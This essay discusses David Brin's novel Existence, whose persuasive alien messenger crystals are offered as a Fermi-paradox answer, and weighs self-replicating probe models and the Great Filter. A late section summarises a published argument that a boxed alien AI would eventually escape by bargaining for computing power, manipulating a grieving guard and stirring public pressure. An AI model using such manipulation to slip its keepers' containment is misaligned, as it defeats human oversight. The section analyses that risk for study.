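# David Brin's Existence: self-copying alien messengers as an answer to the Fermi paradox

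## The Fermi paradox and Brin's survey of its answers, 1950 to 2011

*Existence* is a 2012 science fiction novel by David Brin, an American author with a doctorate in physics. Its alien visitors are messenger crystals, probes that carry emulated minds (software copies or models of living beings). These minds persuade each civilization that finds them to exhaust itself making more crystals. Brin offers this as one answer to why the galaxy looks empty, a question he had surveyed as a scientist in 1983.

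### An expectation and an absence

The Fermi paradox, as the term is now used, is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy holds many civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. His colleague Edward Teller recalled that Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" during a lunch conversation about extraterrestrial beings at Los Alamos in 1950. Fermi never worked on the problem, and the words "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 27 years later, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015). That article also reports that Robert Gray credits the argument to two later authors, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the label makes no difference to the problem, which seems right.

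The expectation comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies a chain of factors to estimate how many technological civilizations exist in the galaxy at one time:

$E = R \times f_g \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$

Here R is the rate at which stars form, $f_g$ the fraction of stars that are stable and have planets, and $n_e$ the number of suitable planets per system. The next three factors are the fractions of cases in which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arises, and L is the number of years such a civilization lasts. Optimistic values give large results. In *Xenology*, a popular article of the 1980s, Brin worked with a million civilizations, about 200 light-years apart on average.

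The equation leaves out travel. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from the observation that no aliens live on Earth now, and asked what could explain this if civilizations were common. Hart thought physics allows travel between stars. A ship that cruises at a tenth of the speed of light, with engines that turn only a third of the fusion energy into motion, would need about nine times its own weight in hydrogen fuel to speed up and slow down again. Lack of time could not explain the absence either. If colonies around the nearest hundred stars each sent out expeditions, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers paused between voyages for as long as a voyage takes.

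Later estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy are longer, but still short compared with the galaxy's age. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives the published range as 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so these estimates are 0.04 to 3 percent of its age.

Even if nobody could have set out when the galaxy was young, because planets and brains take time to develop, others could have set out long before us. Ćirković cites a calculation that the typical Earth-like planet is almost 2 billion years older than the Earth, a head start more than six times as long as the slowest estimate. Probes would use up that head start only if they traveled about as slowly as the Voyager spacecraft. At that speed, a wave of probes would need up to 2 billion years to reach every star, according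 to a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright reported in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026).

### Probes that talk and probes that multiply

The idea that the first visitors might be machines predates Hart's paper. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, argued that radio beacons were a poor way for an advanced society to look for others. If the society's nearest neighbour were 100 light-years away, about a thousand likely stars would lie within that range, and it would have to keep a thousand powerful transmitters running for many years with little hope that anyone was listening. Bracewell suggested that it send a probe to each star instead. The probe, armoured and powered by starlight, would orbit where temperatures suit life and wait for radio signals. It would play back any it received, and the inhabitants would notice echoes delayed by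 seconds or minutes. If they repeated the echo, the probe's computer would begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation, and then converse with them.

Bracewell probes are all built at home, so a thousand cost a thousand times as much as one. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician who studied self-copying machines, builds copies of itself from asteroids or moons at its destination, and the copies fly on. Wiley points out that its makers therefore pay only for the first generation. If each probe made one copy at every stop, 37 doublings would turn one probe into about 137 billion. That is more than the number of stars in the galaxy, which Wright and colleagues (2014) put at around 100 billion in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*.

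In 1980 Tipler added this machine to Hart's argument. He argued that self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy in less than 300 million years, even with rockets no faster than present ones, yet nobody has seen any. His conclusion is the title of Tipler (1981), *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that a prudent civilization would never release machines that might multiply out of control.

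Wiley estimated how many alien probes should be in the solar system today. The estimate multiplies the number of stellar societies that ever arose, colonies included (100,000 to 10 billion), by the share that launch probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each one launches (one to ten) and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The low values give 100 probes and the high values give 100 billion. Wiley calls this absurd and takes it as a measure of how serious the paradox is. However, the number could be lower than 100, because that figure assumes 100,000 societies, and Hart and Tipler deny that there were so many.

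The novel's messenger crystal combines features of both designs. It converses, as Bracewell's probe does, and it multiplies, but it has no factory and needs a host civilization to build the copies.

### Brin's catalogue

By the early 1980s the field had split between optimists, who expected other civilizations to exist, and those who took the silence as proof that humanity is alone. Brin (1983) reviewed both sides' arguments in *The Great Silence*, aiming to catalogue the possible explanations. The title is Brin's term for the absence of any detectable trace of other civilizations. It covers unvisited planets, quiet radio bands and an apparently untouched asteroid belt, so it is broader than the absence of colonists that Hart discussed. A page on Brin's website, *David Brin looks at space exploration and seti*, describes the paper as a comparison of theories that avoids arguing for a favourite.

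Brin extended the Drake equation to organize the explanations. According to a lecturer's summary of his paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, the chance of contact depends on the number of civilizations, how many systems each has settled, and whether aliens approach other species or avoid them. The number of systems a civilization has settled depends on how fast it expands and how long its colonies survive. Each explanation of the silence then becomes a claim that one of these quantities is much smaller than it seems.

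| Factor that would have to be small | Explanations in Brin's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Suitable planets, and life on them | The step from organic chemicals to living cells is rare; spacefarers break up planets for material |
| Intelligence and technology | Minds like ours are an evolutionary fluke; earlier settlers wiped out the local higher animals |
| Lifetime of a civilization | War, exhausted resources, a retreat from technology, deadly probes |
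| Speed of expansion | Stable populations feel no pressure to move; immortals avoid risk |
| Survival of colonies | Overcrowded older worlds ruin themselves behind the advancing frontier |
| Willingness to make contact | Earth is a zoo or in quarantine; others keep quiet out of fear |

Brin considered some entries more promising than others. Brin doubted that intelligence was the bottleneck, because unrelated animals on Earth have often evolved similar bodies and abilities, and dolphins and apes evolved comparable intelligence separately. Most of the popular article covers what Brin called the migration holocaust, in which settlers driven by population pressure strip a planet, die out or move on, and leave it to recover for tens of millions of years. Brin noted that the dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, close to the 60 million years that Eric Jones of Los Alamos had calculated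 for filling the galaxy, and wondered whether Earth might be the first "nursery world" in the region to recover. Brin placed the link to the dinosaurs near the bottom of the list of possibilities. The lecturer objected that making Earth the first to recover violates Brin's own rule of non-exclusiveness.

The most useful part of the paper is Brin's assumption that diversity will prevail among civilizations unless some mechanism enforces conformity. An explanation of the silence must therefore hold for nearly all of them, since one exception could fill the galaxy. Hart had used the same reasoning against the idea that aliens prefer contemplation to travel. That preference would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history, and a tendency that held 90 percent of the time would not explain the silence. For example, if 10,000 civilizations arise and each independently has a 99.9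 percent chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation assumes that civilizations act independently. If one civilization can decide the fate of the others, a single exception may cause the silence instead of breaking it. Deadly probes work this way. Brin took them from fiction. Fred Saberhagen had written of "Berserkers", killing machines that some civilization let loose, and Gregory Benford had imagined a paranoid species whose self-copying probes spread through the galaxy, home in on new radio traffic and bomb its source. If one species in 10,000 builds such probes, the other 9,999 die soon after they discover radio, however curious or fond of travel they are. According to the lecturer's summary, Brin concluded that deadly probes fit all the facts and all the philosophical principles, unlike most of the explanations in his catalogue.

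Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against probes programmed to attack civilizations that send signals. Television broadcasts from the early 1950s passed the star Tau Ceti, 12 light-years away, in the 1960s. A probe that left there at once, at a tenth of the speed of light, would arrive in the 2080s. The past decades are evidence against a probe already in the solar system and programmed to strike at the first signal. The economist Robin Hanson raised a better objection when he asked why such probes would not also colonize the systems they visited. Colonies would give them more probes and deny resources to rivals, and the colonies would also be visible.

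### The Great Filter

Hanson's objection is part of a more general argument. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads among the stars: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and an explosion of colonization. Nothing visible in the universe seems to have completed the last step, so at least one step must be far less likely than it appears. Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes completing all nine steps so unlikely.

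Humanity's prospects depend heavily on where the filter lies. If the hard step was an early one, such as the first living cell, we have already passed it and the silence is no cause for alarm. If the early steps are easy, the obstacle must lie between our present stage and travel to other stars, and the silence is evidence that civilizations like ours almost always fail. Hanson concluded that signs of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, which many people find perverse. If life began independently on Mars, its origin would no longer be a candidate for the hard step behind us, and more of the filter would have to lie ahead.

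The fossil record shows that life appeared early on Earth, but this is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson showed why with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very rare, but when all five locks do open within the hour, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Any species able to study its own past is in the same position as the lucky lock-picker, so the time a hard step took is no guide to how hard it was.

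Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies behind us, in biology. Explanations based on how societies behave face the problem of non-exclusiveness again, because they must hold almost without exception. Hanson also did not think that retreating into simulated worlds would keep a civilization at home, because even virtual-reality addicts would want more matter and energy to run their computers. A messenger crystal that ruins its hosts would be a filter ahead of us, and this argument applies to it as well.

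### Two forerunners of the crystals

Brin had already written about a galaxy full of competing machines in "Lungfish", a story in the 1986 collection *The River of Time*. It concerns ancient probes in the asteroid belt. Self-replicating machines from different makers compete for raw material and pursue conflicting missions, so they come to resemble an ecology, or even a society, more than a single fleet of killers.

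Brin seems to have reused the setting and premise of "Lungfish" late in *Existence*, but it is uncertain whether he reused much of the text. Drashner1 (2015), in *A River of Time*, a reader's post on a science fiction forum, reports that Brin incorporated the story, though not in a way the reader found entirely satisfying. The Well-Rounded Geek (2013), a blog review, describes a late part of the novel, set 25 years after the rest, in which people find a killer machine from old wars in the asteroid belt while an older race of lurkers watches. This is recognizably the world of "Lungfish". However, the page for the novel on David Brin's website presents four shorter pieces, including "The Smartest Mob" and "Shoresteading", but not "Lungfish".

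The idea of a message that gets its finders to copy it appeared in print shortly before the novel. The science historian George Dyson wrote *Interstellar Viruses* for the website Edge, in answer to its question for 2009, *What Will Change Everything?* He started from a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that one could send a cat itself over a data link instead of a picture of it. Dyson reasoned that a life form that can exist as code can travel at the speed of light as a signal. It can spread even if nearly every transmission misses, because sending code takes few resources. It needs only a receiver that has invented the digital computer. Humans who picked up such a code would copy it at once, and laboratories all over the world would try to decipher it. Sooner or later someone would run it, on purpose or by accident, and the code would then draw on local resources as a virus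 draws on a cell.

Dyson offered this as a possible answer to Fermi: "We've arrived! Now help us unpack!" He had described a version of the theory to Teller, then 91, over lunch, and Teller advised turning it into a science fiction novel. Brin's crystals work similarly, but they travel as solid objects and rely on persuasion, while Dyson's code relies on curiosity. Dyson also left open what happens to the host. A virus that its host survives would explain why visitors might be here unnoticed, but the host would fall silent only if copying the virus destroyed it.

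## The 2012 novel: how the crystals spread and how humanity answers

### The find

*Existence* takes place around 2050, on an Earth that has been through several bad decades and has mostly coped. The seas have risen, terrorists have made nuclear attacks, and refugees crowd cities such as San Diego, according to *David Brin*, Metro Silicon Valley's introduction to an excerpt. Brin told Cooper (2012) that humanity has done well enough by then to suffer only a medium-sized mass extinction. A group of trillionaires wants to end democracy and set up a feudal order that gives up technological progress for stability, according to Booker's (2012) review, *A Complicated Existence*.

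Gerald Livingstone is an astronaut who clears debris from orbit. In the opening chapter, which the publisher Orbit offers as *Read a sample from EXISTENCE by David Brin*, he floats in a bubble near a space station and steers a 30-kilometer cable that whirls about 2,000 kilometers above him. Grabbers at its ends catch old rocket parts and fling them into the atmosphere to burn up. This time the target glows in too many shades of blue and seems to have no facets or flat surfaces. Gerald catches it, and within an hour rumors of an alien artifact fill the network. In Lightspeed's interview *David Brin*, Brin describes the crystal as about a meter long, but Tam Hunt, who also interviewed him, calls it football-sized.

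The object is a messenger crystal that holds dozens of emulated minds from different species. Its first word is "Greeting", and some people suspect a hoax. The crystal prefers to communicate with Gerald because he touched it first, and its passengers compete for his attention while giving answers that Kirkus Reviews (2012) found "peculiarly evasive". The crystal runs on light, so the investigators keep it in the dark to make the passengers stop shoving one another aside and hold a proper discussion. *Our Existence (part 1)*, which Wyrd Smythe wrote about halfway through reading the book, is the source for that detail and also gives the best description of how the crystals travel.

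### From launch to activation

Powerful lasers on the ground launch a crystal towards a promising planetary system by pushing on its light sail, a thin sheet that gains speed from the pressure of light. Brin says a small laser-launched probe could travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so a crystal would need a thousand years to reach a star 100 light-years away. The crystal folds its sail to protect it during the cruise. Smythe reports that Brin compares the crystals to seeds. They are cheap to make and inert on the way, and their makers send out so many that the effort can succeed even if nearly all of them fail.

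At its destination the crystal reopens its sail, and starlight slows it down. The one that reached our solar system also swung past the Sun and Jupiter many times, losing speed on each pass, and dipped through the upper atmosphere of Venus. Slowing down took decades and perhaps centuries. The crystal has no engine, so it depends on its sail and very accurate aim. A commenter under the post doubted that it could arrive at a tenth of the speed of light and still slow down enough for the Sun to capture it.

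The crystal then waits, for millions of years if necessary. Many crystals came down on Earth, and the fall damaged or destroyed most of them. People took those they found for gods or gifts from the gods. They carved some into crystal skulls, and another became the sacred stone of the Kaaba in Mecca, according to Patheos' *Review of Existence by David Brin*. In a study guide to the novel, Brin (2013) mentions rumours of such falls across 9,000 years, with some messengers offering welcome and others warnings. None of the early finders had the industry to build a copy, so a crystal that landed too soon was wasted.

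A crystal in orbit stores energy from sunlight and becomes active when somebody touches it. Its passengers then make their offer: "Join us."

### Why send an object

Brin has argued outside the novel that a civilization that wants to be noticed may do better to invest in a waiting probe than to transmit signals. SETI has traditionally hoped for aliens who constantly broadcast powerful signals in all directions, but few societies would pay for that. In the Lightspeed interview, Brin described a cheaper way to transmit. The senders would already know which nearby planets have oxygen atmospheres, perhaps a thousand or perhaps fifty thousand. Hardly any of these would have a new technological civilization at a given moment, so the senders would aim a brief radio "ping" at each planet once a year or once a century and listen for a reply.

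A single ping costs far less than a probe, but senders must keep pinging for as long as they hope to catch a new civilization, while a probe makes the journey once. Over ten million years, one ping a century adds up to 100,000 pings per planet, so a probe that lasts that long is cheaper if it costs less than 100,000 times as much as a ping. With one ping a year, that limit rises to ten million times.

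This comparison assumes that the senders are still alive to send the last ping. A probe keeps working after its makers die, which matters a great deal in the novel because nearly all of them are dead. It can also keep its makers' location secret. Unlike Bracewell's senders, the makers of a messenger crystal supply the resources for only the first ones, because each host civilization supplies the resources for its copies.

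Brin presented all of this as a possibility, telling Hunt that small, long-lasting probes "might be a principal means" by which species make others aware of them. He added that such probes might have difficulty landing on Earth, and that scientists have long wondered whether some are hidden in the asteroid belt or under the Moon's surface.

### The offer

Most of the species aboard the crystal are extinct, although some humans in the novel hope that "Join us" is an invitation to a federation of living worlds. The aliens' emulated minds tell humanity that no civilization survives in the long run, and that the best humanity can do is preserve a few of its members in crystals of its own. The crystal carries instructions for building these, and in return for building them, the host can send emulated minds of its own people along with the others.

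Patheos compares the crystals to a virus that tends to consume the civilizations that accept this message. The belief causes the damage, because a society that expects to die whatever it does has little reason to save anything for its own future and can put everything it has into making copies. When it collapses, its passengers travel on to the next host as further proof that nobody survives. Humanity's investigators take a long time to work this out, but they finally conclude, in Booker's account, that the friendly invitation could bring down human civilization.

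The passengers may well be sincere, since their home worlds really are dead. But they are a poor sample of the galaxy's civilizations, because only species that accepted the offer are aboard. A species that refused and then flourished for a million years would be absent, so a host could question every passenger and still learn nothing about how refusal turns out.

The trap doesn't need a designer. In an interview about another of his stories, Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Brin said that viruses have no intentions, but make so many copies of themselves that a few happen to develop tricks that look very clever from outside. He said *Existence* features one such trick, making whole civilizations "sneeze" across the cosmos. On this view, crystals whose passengers happened to argue more persuasively would be copied more often, and after enough hosts most crystals would carry persuasive passengers.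 When Hunt asked about probes that devour everything in their path, Brin answered that Earth's continued existence disproves them. He thought much subtler forms of predation were possible, and that some might arise from basic misunderstandings.

### Rival crystals and older machines

Humanity might have trusted Gerald's crystal for longer if it had been the only one. Peng Xiang Bin makes a poor living off the Chinese coast by salvaging houses flooded by the rising sea. Under one mansion he finds a hidden cache containing a box with the warning "Inhabited by Demons", according to David Brin's website. The box leads him to a second working crystal, whose passengers insist that Gerald's aliens are liars.

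This could be an honest warning or a competitor's sales pitch, and the humans have no easy way to tell. According to Rybicki's reader's review, *Existence* (2014), most of the aliens' "mail" wants to be replicated, and much of it conflicts with the rest. Powerful political factions compete for control of the crystals but cannot simply seize them, because each crystal communicates only through its finder, according to *Existence (a novel)* (2012), a review on the blog The Left Bank Café. Kirkus Reviews describes Gerald's crystal as merely favouring him.

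Humans find the remnants of thousands more visitors in the asteroid belt, along with older mechanical probes. According to Rybicki, self-replicating von Neumann machines came first, then the crystals. The reviews describe the fighting among them differently. *Existence (a novel)* describes an all-encompassing war in the belt a hundred million years ago. In Booker's account, the old probes have lain dormant since roughly the time of the dinosaurs, until the discovery and questioning of Gerald's crystal somehow reactivates them. Many then destroy one another in a short war over the quarrels of makers who seem to have died out ages ago. Both accounts can be right if the machines fought twice. Robins (2013), in *Book Review*, recognized this last third of the novel as a vastly expanded version of "Lungfish", Brin's earlier story about such machines.

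### Humanity's answer

Humanity declines the offer for now and sets out to learn more before making a final decision. It sends its own emulated minds beyond the solar system as observers. Many of the main characters go along as software, in millions of copies, on a mission that might take hundreds of years. Booker found this inconclusive and thought readers would have to wait for sequels. *Existence by David Brin*, a review on the science fiction site Orion's Arm, identifies two jumps of many years near the end as the story's biggest weakness.

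The observers are uncomfortably similar to the crystals. They too are emulated minds, sent out in great numbers by a species that has met the crystals' passengers. Unlike the crystals, they travel to find out what is happening in the galaxy, for a civilization that intends to survive long enough to receive their reports.

Scientists use alien technology to give physical bodies to many of the species stored in the crystals, and these species are living on Earth when the novel ends, around the end of the century. The passengers had argued that a stored copy is the most a species can hope for, but the bodies given to some of them contradict this. Robins reads the novel as a "mostly hopeful" response to the stark central message of "Lungfish". That hope is limited because the novel ends within a century of the discovery, far too early to show whether humanity escapes the fate of the other species.

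### Artificial minds on Earth

AI is so common in the novel's 2050 that people write "ai" in lower case and build it into other words. It tracks its users' gaze, the widening of their pupils and the words they only half pronounce to anticipate what they want. It is also limited. In the first chapter, the computer's model forecasts a difficult catch, and Hachi, a capuchin monkey wired into the controls, makes the final corrections to the cable because a million generations of swinging from branches have given him the right instincts. The Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence, seems to have fizzled out.

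These systems are not conscious either, though Smythe had found one exception by the middle of the book. A young girl has uploaded her rat's brain and keeps the technique secret. The rat mind has escaped into the network, where it gets into everything and looks for a mate. Orion's Arm calls it a possible superintelligence. It is an emulated mind, like the crystals' passengers, so the first conscious software made on Earth comes from copying an animal, with little contribution from the clever programs that run everything else.

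Brin places short inserts between the chapters, some of which he calls "interlidoludes". One of them, according to David Brin's website, describes how people will keep their "machine mind" offspring loyal to humans. The word "offspring" fits the novel because, as Pentapod notes in *Review of 'Existence' on 'Goodreads'*, humanity comes to define a human being by shared beliefs and upbringing rather than DNA. By the end, certain kinds of AI have full human status, as do uplifted dolphins (dolphins whose intelligence people have raised), resurrected Neanderthals and the "auties", autistic people with unusual abilities.

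The alien minds that threaten humanity are software running inside a crystal, but some minds that began as software on Earth become fellow citizens. The Partially Examined Life's *Brin on Sci-Fi and Philosophy* (2014), a summary of a podcast with Brin, places the book's ultimate hope in this widening of "humanity" beyond biological humans. Brin similarly told Lightspeed that he wanted uplifted animals to join human culture as additional voices, not as slaves, and that artificial intelligences might join too. He expected this to involve years of mistakes and pain, and thought openness would reduce both.

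### Seven hundred ways to fail

The crystals are only one of the dangers in the book. Many of the inserts come from "Pandora's Cornucopia", a fictional reference work that catalogues the ways humanity might destroy itself and some things it has done right. The Lifeboat Foundation, a real organization that ranks threats to humanity, helped Brin with the subject, and in the novel it is still at work a generation from now. Brin's website gives the number of pitfalls as seven hundred.

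Some of these dangers are less familiar than war or plague. One insert describes how, as knowledge grows, experts know more and more about less and less, until society breaks into closed professions and stagnates like a termite hive. It credits the internet with saving humanity from this by letting unlicensed people do skilled work, and suggests that earlier empires would not have let such a thing spread. Many alien civilizations may therefore have known enough science to build an internet but had political systems that wouldn't allow it. Another insert imagines friendly aliens who have solved all our problems and will share the solutions for a price. A third describes feudalism as the usual human condition since the first written records, which suggests that the trillionaires' plot is a serious obstacle, not just a subplot.

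In June 2012, the month *Existence* was published, Brin announced in a blog post the winners of a contest he had held among his Facebook followers for the best explanation of why we seem to be alone. The prize was a copy of the novel. He also pointed readers to a discussion of Hanson's Great Filter and wrote, "That's the core topic in my new novel," which is a wider subject than the crystals. He suggested to Cooper that the Fermi paradox might have a simple explanation, that it is terribly hard for any species to rise high enough to build an interstellar culture and perhaps none has yet managed it.

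Brin's favourite explanation for the Fermi paradox at the time was ocean worlds, rather than crystals or self-destruction. He told Lightspeed that Earth orbits near the inner edge of the Sun's habitable zone and may have an unusual amount of dry land for a living planet. If most inhabited worlds are covered by ocean, their intelligent species would resemble dolphins, whales or squid, and without hands or fire they could never build starships. In Hanson's terms, we would then already have passed much of the filter.

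## Could self-copying messengers silence a galaxy?

To explain the silence, the crystals must spread and also stop nearly every civilization that might otherwise fill the galaxy. Natural selection makes the first requirement fairly plausible, but the second is much harder to defend.

### Selection without a plan

Crystals would evolve if copies mostly resembled their originals but varied somewhat, and if some variations changed how many copies the next host made. The novel's crystals meet all these conditions. A host follows the instructions in the crystal it found, so most of the contents carry over. It also adds emulated minds of its own people, and it could leave out passengers it dislikes or build a better sail. Crystals that persuade more hosts leave more copies, whatever their makers intended. Makers who only wanted to share their poetry could start a line of crystals that, a hundred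 hosts later, destroys civilizations through persuasion.

Engineers could not easily prevent this. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) argues that designers could stop self-replicating probes from evolving with error-correcting codes and a fixed limit on generations. Those safeguards work against copying errors, but a crystal's host changes the contents on purpose, in its own factories, and can remove any safeguard it finds.

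However, selection favors crystals that make more copies, and the host's ruin is only a side effect. Suppose one host launches 10 million crystals in a final effort and collapses, while another launches 1,000 a year for a million years. The second launches a billion in total. Wiley notes that Ebola does not always kill enormous numbers of people, because its victims die too quickly to infect many others. A biologist commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) described a virus that lies dormant in some of the bacteria it infects, and those bacteria stay healthy and keep multiplying for years. Over a long enough time, selection might therefore produce mild crystals whose hosts stay alive, active and quite noticeable.

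Competition could instead favor greedy crystals. If several kinds of crystal reach the same host, as they do in the novel, a kind that uses the host's resources sparingly may lose them to a greedier rival. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and the scenario needs the greedy crystals to win almost everywhere.

### What needing a host changes

A self-replicating probe needs only raw material and energy, so it can multiply in almost any star system. Brin's crystals rely on toolmakers to copy them, so they can't multiply in a system that has no life, or only life that doesn't make tools.

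This makes crystals slower to spread but harder to rule out. Brin told Hunt, "The simplistic eat-everything alien probe was never mine," and dismissed the idea because the Earth still exists. That argument is somewhat weak, since nobody could live on a planet that probes had already consumed. The apparently untouched asteroid belt is better evidence against such probes. Neither fact counts against crystals, which would have left the Earth and the asteroids alone for billions of years.

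The eat-everything probe resembles one that Carl Sagan and William Newman described in their 1983 reply to Frank Tipler. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that self-replicating probes would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, though they assumed much faster copying than Tipler had. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) gives their figures as 150 generations and about $10^{47}$ probes, which would then start to eat one another. Sagan and Newman concluded that every civilization able to build such machines would see that doing so was suicidal and refrain.

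That conclusion runs into non-exclusiveness, because a single reckless civilization would be enough. One commenter pointed out that people built nuclear weapons even though those are suicidal too. Wiley also thinks the danger is exaggerated. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, roughly one per star. A human body has about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway probe somewhere in the galaxy is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, and lower still with good engineering. This assumes that probes copy themselves at least as reliably as cells do, which nobody can check. The comparison still shows that the number of copies alone is no reason to expect disaster.

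Wiley's larger complaint is that later models of galactic exploration left out self-replicating probes, mainly because of Sagan and Newman's paper and a 2005 argument by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand. Chyba and Hand suggested that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow their expansion. Wiley answers that a predator born on one side of the home star can never catch the probes moving away on the other side, so predators would leave only a "shadow" of unvisited stars. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) tested the idea by applying standard predator-prey equations to a network of stars with both kinds of probe travelling between them. The predators did not reduce the prey enough to explain the silence. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) reached the same conclusion with their own model in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating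 Probes*. Wars like the ones in the novel's asteroid belt would therefore probably not keep ordinary self-replicating probes in check.

Sagan and Newman's objection doesn't apply to the crystals, because a machine without a factory can't run out of control. Wiley also proposes dismissing any story about runaway probes that we can't imagine happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans. The crystals pass this test, because while it is hard to imagine such a group turning into a cancer, it is much easier to imagine it adopting a ruinous belief and recruiting others.

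### A chain of hosts, with invented numbers

Whether a line of crystals grows or dies out depends on how many new hosts each host produces. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Nobody has data on these quantities, and several could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

| Step | More persuasive crystals | Less persuasive crystals |
|---|---|---|
| One host launches | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
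| Reach a system that will have toolmakers (1 in 100,000) | 100 | 100 |
| Still work when somebody finds them (5 percent) | 5 | 5 |
| Finders accept the offer (30 or 15 percent) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A chain grows if more than 20 percent of hosts accept. At 30 percent acceptance, each host yields 1.5 new hosts, so after ten generations the line would have about 58 hosts for every one it started with. At 15 percent, each host yields 0.75, and the chain averages about four hosts in total, counting the first. After ten generations it would almost certainly be gone. Selection would therefore favor more persuasive passengers. It would also favor passengers who talk their hosts into launching more crystals, because doubling the number launched has the same effect as doubling the acceptance rate.

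A line of crystals can die out even if it grows on average. If chance alone decides which crystals succeed, a line that starts from one host and averages 1.5 new hosts per host still dies out about 42 percent of the time, usually within the first few generations. A line that survives could be recruiting almost a million hosts per generation after 34 generations, if the galaxy supplied that many. If each generation lasts 10 million years, most of it spent waiting for toolmakers, this would take 340 million years. That is slower than most estimates for self-replicating probes, but only a few percent of the galaxy's age.

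### Spreading is not filtering

A chain of crystals can keep growing even if most civilizations escape it. Suppose that 80 percent of civilizations receive a crystal and 30 percent of those accept. The crystals then stop 24 percent of civilizations, so 760 out of 1,000 escape, and any one of them might fill the galaxy. To leave fewer than one on average, the crystals would have to stop more than 99.9 percent. Even if every recipient accepted, the 200 civilizations that never received a crystal would remain.

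The best reply is that civilizations may receive the offer more than once. They would have to keep refusing for as long as new crystals arrive, because accepting even once may be fatal. If each offer has an independent 30 percent chance of being accepted, fewer than one civilization in 1,000 would refuse 20 in a row.

The invented numbers above give fewer than 20 offers. Even if every civilization became a host, there would be an average of only 100 crystals per system with toolmakers, and five would still work when somebody found them. About 17 percent of civilizations would refuse all five. Each host would have to launch 40 million crystals instead of 10 million to raise the number of offers to 20. That increase isn't absurd, but it means the crystals have to do far better than merely spread.

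The offers are also unlikely to be independent. A species that has understood the trap once will probably recognize it again and teach its children about it. But that lesson may not last a million years, and the rival crystals in the novel show how a second crystal can exploit distrust of the first. The main uncertainty in the scenario seems to be how far these effects offset each other.

Acceptance also has to be fatal. A civilization might build a few thousand crystals as a memorial and carry on, or one country might accept while the others refuse. The crystals are even less likely to silence a civilization that has settled other stars. Wiley argues that settled systems would be too isolated to cause one another's collapse. In a rough example, a home system sends out one ship with 200 colonists every 20 years, an average of only 50 for each of four neighbors. If the systems collapse independently,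 the chance that all of them collapse is the product of their individual chances. For ten systems that each have a 90 percent chance of collapse, that is about 35 percent.

Wiley's argument covers people and goods, and although Wiley mentions that some "remarkably destructive meme" might pass between the stars, he sets it aside because it has nothing to do with overpopulation or scarce resources. A crystal is this kind of meme. It weighs very little and the host supplies everything needed to destroy itself, so distance offers less protection than Wiley's figures suggest. The crystals would still have to persuade the inhabitants of each system separately.

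### Can a host make the offer safe?

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no procedure can guarantee that a complex alien message is safe to study, whether it arrives by radio or in a probe. If so, even a careful host could not study the crystal without some danger of acceptance. People can print a simple picture or a plain text and examine it on paper, where only its meaning can do harm. A large message may contain diagrams, algorithms or compressed data that nobody could work through by hand. Reading it requires a computer, which would be running alien code.

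Hippke and Learned's main example is a message that contains an AI and promises a library of knowledge. Its human keepers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They still have to talk to it, or there would be no point in running it. It can offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or appeal to a guard whose daughter is dying. News may leak, and a public movement may demand the AI's release. Hippke and Learned reason that if the chance of escape never falls to zero, the AI will eventually get out. A 1 percent chance each year amounts to a 63 percent chance over a century. This assumes that the keepers never end the experiment or get better at containing the AI.

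The crystal's passengers work in much the same way. Ellery dismisses the danger of a hostile signal infecting our computers because its senders would need detailed knowledge of those machines. That is a reasonable argument about a computer virus, but it doesn't apply to passengers who learn our language and then talk to us. A single crystal is easier to contain than a repeated radio message, which Hippke and Learned say nobody could keep secret. Its finders can lock it in a dark room, as they do in the novel. This advantage disappears once people are finding crystals in many places.

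The argument shows that the risk cannot be zero, but it does not show that 99.9 percent of civilizations would succumb. Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

### What stopped the first makers?

The civilization that built the first crystals had not received one. If it died of an unrelated cause, then civilizations were already dying without crystals. If it survived, it should be visible, unless it did not want to expand. Its own invention may have ruined it, but without a crystal full of extinct species as evidence, it would have been harder to convince anyone that no civilization survives.

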